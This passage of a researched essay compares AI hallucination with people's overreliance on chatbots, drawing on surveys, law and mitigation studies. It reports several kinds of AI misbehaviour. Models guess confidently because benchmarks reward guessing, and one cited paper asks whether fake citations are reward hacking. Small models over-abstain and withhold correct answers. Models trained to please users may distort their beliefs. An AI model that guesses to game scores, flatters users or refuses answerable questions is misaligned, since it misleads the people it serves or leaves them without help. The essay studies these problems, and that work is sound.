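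False information fits the scale much better than loss of agency does. Under toxic content, the scale gives "harmful misinformation affecting thousands" as an example of minor harm and a global breakdown of truth and trust as an example of catastrophe. Experts could match false information to one of these levels, but to score loss of agency they had to imagine a chain of events that ended in deaths, financial losses or a failed democracy.

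The five-year horizon also makes errors seem more urgent than dependence. An invented drug dose can hurt somebody the same day, but a profession whose beginners stopped learning a skill would still have most of its experienced members in 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture severe harm from a security failure than from gradual social change.

One question asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24, without using the scale. Overreliance came eighth, twelve places higher than in the severity ranking. False information dropped out of the top five, which were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people see only personalised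 misinformation that matches what they already believe. Two of the top five involve falsehood, but neither is mainly about accidental errors by a model.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for why overreliance ranked higher. Experts may have been thinking of something the scale doesn't measure, or they may have picked risks outside their own field that had been in the news. The second explanation is plausible because everyone answered this question, while only people who claimed expertise in a risk scored its severity.

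The experts' written reasons are more informative than the ranking because they cover how reversible a harm is and how much is already being done about it, which the severity score does not measure. One expert who chose overreliance said it develops silently and becomes extremely difficult to reverse once institutions depend on it. Another chose loss of agency because "it will be highly neglected over the next 5 years", although the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come in those years. The study also did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk.

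A survey of AI researchers found even less agreement. Karanam, of University College London, reports that when researchers named their main worry, 11% said malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation, 7% jobs and only 3% a threat to human existence. "Misinformation" could again mean either mistakes or lies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does not rank the two harms. It treats invented information as a reliability problem, a type of malfunction. It places weaker critical thinking and automation bias under risks to human autonomy, which it classes as systemic, along with effects on jobs. This division makes sense for finding causes, since engineers can repair malfunctions but not users' habits. It is less helpful for uncaught errors, which involve both a malfunction and a habit.

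### What 80,508 users worry about

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. People from 159 countries gave 80,508 interviews in 70 languages, and Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewer first asked people what they hoped AI would do for them, then whether it could develop in ways contrary to their values. Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and people raised an average of 2.3 concerns each.

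The most common concern, raised by 26.7% of people, was unreliability, which covered hallucinations, fake citations and the burden of checking. Jobs and the economy came second (22.3%), followed by autonomy and agency (21.9%) and cognitive atrophy (16.3%), which covered lost skills, passivity and weaker critical thinking. For many people, unreliability was one of several worries rather than the main one. Concern about jobs was the best predictor of whether somebody viewed AI negatively overall.

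The order partly depends on how Anthropic drew the categories. The "autonomy and agency" category included people becoming passive, which is close to dependence, but also employers or companies forcing AI on people, which is not. The share of people who raised autonomy, cognitive atrophy or both lies between 21.9%, if everyone who worried about atrophy also mentioned autonomy, and 38.2%, if nobody raised both. It could therefore be above or below the 26.7% for unreliability. Adding misinformation, at 13.6%, to unreliability would leave the comparison just as uncertain.

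Anthropic also compared benefits with the harms that could accompany them. For this analysis, it looked for substantial discussion of each harm anywhere in the interview, which is probably why the shares differ from those above. It recorded whether people had seen the harm themselves or only expected it.

| Harm | Raised it | Had seen it | Only expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 37% | 29% | 8% |
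| Economic displacement | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |

People were about twice as likely to raise unreliability as cognitive atrophy, and more than three times as likely to have seen it. Unreliability was also the only harm that more people raised than its matching benefit, which was better decisions (22%). The matching benefit for cognitive atrophy was learning, which 33% raised. "Illusory productivity" means that AI fails to save time overall, for instance because people spend the time checking its answers. Some of that harm also comes from errors.

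These people were active Claude users, so the sample left out anyone who had given up on chatbots because of their mistakes or avoided them for fear of losing a skill. It probably understates both worries. For every harm in the table, people who valued the matching benefit were more likely than others to raise the harm, and the worries did not come mainly from people who disliked AI. A lawyer in Israel who used AI to review contracts, for example, asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

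The wording of the question may have favoured answers about unreliability. The question was how AI could be *developed* in a way contrary to a person's values, which prompts complaints about the product more than reflections on one's own habits. Models have also become more accurate since the answers were collected in December 2025, so a repeat of the survey might well produce fewer complaints about errors.

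### What firsthand experience can reveal

People can notice an error quickly when a link is dead, a program crashes or a colleague objects. The 29% who had seen unreliability had caught at least one error or heard about it afterwards. Their answers are good evidence that errors are common, but don't cover the errors they missed. One researcher described being caught in "a large, slow hallucination", a series of confident answers that were each wrong in subtle ways. That researcher eventually found out, but others in the same position may not have, and may have told the interviewer that AI was reliable.

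People rarely find out this way that their judgement has declined. Someone who always asks the model never sees how well they would have done alone, and weaker critical thinking makes the decline harder to notice. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers grew more confident with an unreliable chatbot, so self-assessment is a poor guide even over a few minutes. Few people would report experiencing cognitive atrophy if it were rare, but the same would be true if it were common and hard to notice.

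But reports of atrophy can also be mistaken. People forget things and lose concentration for many reasons, and someone who has read warnings about AI may blame the chatbot. One heavy user told the interviewer, "I don't think as much as I used to." That person may have lost some ability, or may be choosing to put in less effort, which they could reverse.

Teachers are better placed to notice cognitive atrophy because they regularly see students work without help. In the interviews, 24% of teachers reported firsthand signs of it, as did 19% of academics and 16% of students. Anthropic counted observations of other people as firsthand experience and presumes the teachers were describing their students. Their reports fit the ALEKS records, in which students did worse on supervised word problems after ChatGPT came out. Some of the reports may also describe students who copied an assignment without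 becoming any less capable.

Only 4% of tradespeople had seen cognitive atrophy, while 45% had learned something with AI. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, and is more likely to be used as a shortcut in schools. This is plausible and fits the experiments in which people who asked for explanations did better than those who asked for answers. But tradespeople also practise much of their work by hand, and they seldom take tests that would reveal a decline in their other skills.

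Lawyers were the group most likely to report errors, and nearly half had encountered unreliability themselves. Yet they were also the most likely to say that AI had improved their decisions. Lawyers have opponents who look for their mistakes, so differences in firsthand reports between occupations may reflect how closely people's work is checked as much as how often they are harmed.

### What the law covers

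Courts have dealt with errors mostly under rules that are older than language models. Lawyers already had a duty not to cite false authorities, so judges could punish them for citing invented cases without new legislation. Courts have also applied defamation law to AI, but in different ways. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025, but a civil court in Munich held Google liable in May 2026 for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, according to PPC Land. The Munich decision makes the company that could have prevented an error liable for it, as Wachter and colleagues wanted. It is unclear whether courts elsewhere will follow.

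The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires companies to design *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but PPC Land reports that the EU's Council and Parliament agreed on 7 May to postpone them to 2027.

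Even when they apply, these duties will address only part of the problem. They cover high-risk systems, and an office worker who asks a chatbot about a contract clause is not normally using one. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to raise the catch rate, and the Act does not require anyone to measure that rate. The competence requirement comes closer to the strong dependence thesis because it is based on the idea that a safe system needs human skill. But it depends on employers finding competent people, which would become harder if beginners stopped acquiring the skill.

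Newer laws on chatbots mostly concern emotional reliance. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human when users might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children to take breaks. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate people, which would require providers to watch for emotional dependence and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Such a reminder might help a lonely person who talks to a chatbot all evening, but it would not help a student who pastes in a word problem and copies the answer within seconds.

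The experts in the Delphi study would probably approve of making companies responsible. They gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for nearly every risk, and users much less. One objected that assigning responsibility to the people AI affects "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". That argument is strongest for errors, because a developer can correct a false statement without the user's help. For overreliance, another expert pointed to the businesses that buy or license models, because they can ignore even effective safeguards and have reasons to.

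Errors are also easier to take to court than dependence. A programmer who never learned to debug would struggle to show when the injury happened or that a coding assistant caused it. The difference in legal attention is therefore weak evidence about which harm is greater, but it supports the claim that lawmakers have neglected cognitive dependence.

That neglect is only partial. Supervised exams and professional licences already require people to show what they can do alone, which protects skills whether or not their designers had AI in mind. But most of these tests come at the start of a career, so a doctor who passed them twenty years ago could lose a skill through disuse without having to retake them.

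## Can either harm be reduced without worsening the other?

Reducing errors may lead people to check less, and reducing dependence may slow them down or leave them with fewer right answers. How far developers can reduce errors depends on what causes them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper argues that a model's initial training makes some false statements unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

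### Why models get rare facts wrong

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. A model can learn to spell because the same patterns recur in millions of sentences, but no pattern connects a person's name with a birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the task to sorting pet photographs by the animal's birthday. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it would keep getting the birthdays wrong however many photographs it saw.

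The paper turns this intuition into a lower limit on errors. Suppose the model had to sort a pile of statements, half of them true and half false. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

share of false statements it writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it would sort wrongly

The limit holds when possible false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If that text never mentions somebody's birthday, the model can only guess. It would get about half wrong when sorting statements about that birthday into true and false, so nearly every date it writes will be false.

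A second result estimates how many such gaps there are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appear once is an estimate, based on a method of Alan Turing's, of how many birthdays never appeared at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. The birthdays the model gets wrong are not necessarily the ones that appeared once.

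These results apply to a model just after its initial training, and they hold even if the training text contains no errors. They are less about truth than they seem to be. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier theory they build on, a fact is anything that belongs to the kind of text the model learned from. A falsehood that appears throughout that text would therefore count as a fact.

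Invented citations, the best-documented kind of hallucination, also fit the theory badly. Authors, publishers and universities all mention a published work, so most titles should appear more than once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database. If so, developers can avoid most invented citations by having software look up each one, which it would keep doing even when errors are rare.

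Hallucination isn't inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Language models can also say "I don't know", so the question is why they rarely do.

### A test that makes guessing expensive

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that doesn't know a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it declines. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

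On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but made nearly three times as many errors.

The scores matter because developers use them to choose between models, and sometimes to train them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that when developers use a mathematics test to reward a model during training, the model earns nothing for declining to answer. Human raters' preference for confident answers, which Ibrahim and colleagues also blame, likewise discourages models from declining.

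Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right should then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline.

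| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected points if 60% sure | Expected points if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would be serious. They also want the penalty in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of others that reward guessing.

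### Do models respond, and have developers adopted it?

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores the paper reports.

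| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the remedy, three of the four models made about two thirds fewer errors. But all four also gave fewer right answers, so if a developer had reported only accuracy, the product would have seemed to get worse. The remedy also takes three steps instead of one, which adds cost and delay. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, all four models scored better with the remedy.

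The models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, though not often enough. Without the remedy, each model would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 by declining every question.

Users might check less when a model makes fewer errors. GPT-5's errors fell from 44 to 14 in every 100 questions. Users who then stopped checking altogether would be worse off only if they had been catching more than 68% of errors before (1 − 14/44). Few people in experiments catch that many. A model that sometimes says "I don't know" might also remind people that it has limits. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues cannot show whether it would, because they used a model that nearly always answered.

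Weaker models may not respond to the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. When told to decline unless they were more than 75% likely to be right, the models declined 20% of the questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised that rate to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold.

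That kind of caution withholds many correct answers. With the threshold at 50%, one of the models declined 483 of 500 questions, but 32% of its best guesses at them were right, so a user would have lost about 155 correct answers. Training didn't reliably help. Moon trained the same model to follow thresholds, and it then declined nearly every question at a threshold of 75%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer more than 90% of them. The same training worked better on another small model. These results are weak evidence about the best commercial models, which did respond to penalties in the test by Kalai and colleagues.

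No one has established how much hallucination comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes, but do not separate their effects by experiment. If missing knowledge matters more, better scoring will mainly turn wrong answers into refusals, which would still help people who cannot check the answers.

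Some leaderboards now penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score that in effect subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, from 79% right answers and 12% wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right (12 of every 21). With a penalty of 9 points, its score would be −29, below the 0 it would get for declining every question, although the test did not require that much caution.

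Google's models have changed more. The Decoder reported in late 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on this test, while the best Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4%. The test was revised in between, but that could hardly explain so large a fall. Developers can evidently train a strong model to decline questions, though the low rate doesn't measure how many correct answers the model now withholds.

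Artificial Analysis also runs a version of a legal test that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, however good the rest is. But it still publishes results for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised for giving no credit for "I don't know". Developers and testers have only partly adopted the idea.

### Search, sources and stated doubt

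Web search reduces errors but doesn't remove the reward for guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that a search may find nothing convincing, and a guess will still score better on an accuracy test than no answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) proposes a stricter test for products that retrieve documents before they answer. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so a product should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%. The products get no information about the penalty, so the test measures how cautious they are as sold.

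Search products usually attach links to their answers, which could help users check the answers or just reassure them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found in a large experiment that links and citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented. However, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that their 308 participants relied less on a model's wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

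The two results are compatible, since Li and Aral measured trust and Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted particular wrong answers. A real source can help a reader find the error, while an invented one only looks like evidence. But the benefit depends on people opening the link, and few of the workers Lee and colleagues surveyed mentioned doing so.

Explanations did worse than sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues because they made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. The exception was explanations that contradicted themselves, which made people more suspicious of wrong answers. A smooth explanation may therefore help people learn but mislead them when they check the answer, which is a problem because the same person is often doing both.

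There is better evidence for having models express doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

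Expressing doubt can also lead people to reject good answers. Li and Aral found that displaying the AI's confidence made people less willing to trust an answer, whether the confidence was high or low. Ibrahim and colleagues use *underreliance*, the opposite of overreliance, to mean ignoring a system that would have helped. Someone who learns to distrust every hedged answer may be less accurate than someone who accepts them all.

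A model's expressions of doubt are useful if they tend to accompany its wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and expresses doubt about 20. If 8 of the 10 errors are among those 20, a user can catch most of the errors by checking only a fifth of the answers. If the model expresses doubt at random, only about 2 errors will be among the 20, and a user who used to check everything but now skips the confident answers would miss the other 8. Liu and colleagues warn that models' expressions of uncertainty often match their accuracy poorly, so the second case is plausible.

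### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts people before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people given AI advice about the nutritional content of meals. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, click to request it, or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation.

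People disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who already enjoyed hard thinking. Liu and colleagues add that forcing functions take extra mental effort and can make people reject good advice. The 2021 experiment also didn't use a chatbot, whose users can more easily skip the first step by typing a few random words.

Answering a question before seeing the model's answer can help a person find the model's errors. Suppose a person gets 60 of 100 questions right, a model gets 90 right, and the two never give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 54 questions and they'll disagree on the other 46. All 10 of the model's errors are among those 46, so the person can find them all by checking fewer than half of the answers. But the person would be foolish to overrule the model at every disagreement, because the person is right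 in only 6 of the 46 cases.

The method fails when the person and the model make the same mistake, as both might by giving the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. It also uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save, so a lawyer could reasonably use it for the central argument of a brief and skip it for the covering letter.

Liu and colleagues suggest interrupting people only when their behaviour looks careless, for instance when they paste whole paragraphs several times a minute. This would spare careful users. Their study was a first step towards such a system and did not test whether the interruptions help.

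### Hints, practice and tests without AI

Checking a model's output more carefully today doesn't guarantee that somebody will still be able to check it in ten years. The best-tested way to protect learning is to have the model give hints instead of solutions. This prevented the learning loss that Bastani and colleagues found when students in Turkish schools used an ordinary chatbot.

A carefully built AI tutor may improve learning as well as prevent a loss. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students at Harvard either in class or at home with a specially designed AI tutor. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in slightly less time. The tutor had worked solutions to the problems, so it seldom had to work out the physics itself. The experiment compared the tutor with a class, not with an ordinary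 chatbot, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hints.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have added study modes that ask questions and guide students through a problem. But a student can switch the mode off, and the students who most need it have the strongest reason to do so. A school can prevent this on its own computers but not on a phone at home.

People who already have a skill need regular practice more than hints. No trial of this kind with language models has run long enough to show what practice schedule would work. The closest experience comes from aviation, where automatic systems have flown most of each airline flight for decades.

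American rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the Federal Aviation Administration also warned that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. That condition matters because practising during a busy approach would make the flight riskier.

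In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) watched 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. The study was small and didn't follow the same pilots over time, but it is worrying for anyone concerned with judgement that the pilots struggled mainly with the thinking involved in flying.

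It also suggests that people should practise the skills they hand over to a tool. A pilot who steers by hand while the computer navigates gets no practice in navigating. Similarly, a lawyer who writes every sentence but lets a model choose the cases is practising the less important half of the job. A hospital could have doctors do some colonoscopies without the AI tool, but they might miss more adenomas in the patients they examine on those days. Doctors could avoid that by first examining recorded images without the tool and then comparing their findings with the tool's.

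Supervised tests without AI reveal a loss of skill that homework would hide, as the ALEKS placement results did, and they give students a reason to learn. It is unknown whether they prevent much loss, and they take up teachers' time.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the model should behave, accepts that people will rely on Claude for work they cannot do themselves, such as programming. The reliance should fit what the person intends and be something they would endorse on reflection. Under the constitution, Claude should teach somebody who says they want to learn to program, but write the program for somebody who only needs a working one. The constitution also warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests.

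In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values, one of which is human agency. The new version treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that, under the Model Spec, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong.

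Both approaches respect adults who know what they want, but they offer little protection from gradual dependence. A student who pastes in a word problem is clearly asking the model to solve it. An office worker with a deadline might sincerely endorse each use of the model and still regret, after five years, how much they relied on it. A model that has access to only one conversation at a time can't easily detect that this is the hundredth contract the worker has asked it to read.

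Commercial incentives partly discourage companies from reducing these harms. People preferred the less effective designs in the forcing experiment, and users rated Claude higher in conversations that Sharma and colleagues judged more likely to distort the users' beliefs or choices. Training a model to please users in the moment would therefore tend to produce less friction and more agreement. A company also earns more, or keeps more subscribers, when people use its model for more of their work.

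Developers have a stronger incentive to reduce errors than to reduce dependence. Businesses want answers they can use without checking, and a developer can advertise a low hallucination rate. No comparable figure exists for how well customers perform unaided after a year of using a product, so a company that protected its users' skills would have no such figure to advertise. Publishing a standard measure could change that, much as Kalai and colleagues hope that better tests will change how developers handle guessing.

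The table sets out what the evidence supports for each remedy. "Unknown" means that none of the studies described here tested the effect.

| Remedy | Effect on errors | Effect on checking | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for wrong answers in tests | Strong models guess less; small ones barely respond to the size of the penalty | Unknown | Unknown |
| Declining when two answers disagree | Wrong answers fell by a third to two thirds; right answers fell too | Unknown | Unknown |
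| Web search | Fewer errors, but many remain | Unknown | Unknown |
| Links to sources | Unknown | Mixed: more trust even in bad links, but less reliance on wrong answers in one experiment | Unknown |
| Explanations | Unknown | Worse: people relied more on right and wrong answers alike | Helped learners in some trials |
| Stated doubt | Unknown | Less agreement and better accuracy in one experiment; may put people off right answers | Unknown |
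| Deciding before seeing the advice | None on the model's own errors | Less overreliance, at a cost in effort and satisfaction | Unknown |
| Hints instead of solutions | Unknown | Unknown | Prevented the loss seen with an ordinary chatbot |
| Regular practice without AI | None on the model's own errors | Unknown | Unknown for language models; aviation relies on it |
| Supervised tests without AI | None on the model's own errors | Unknown | Reveal losses; whether they prevent them is unknown |
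| Developers' instructions about dependence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
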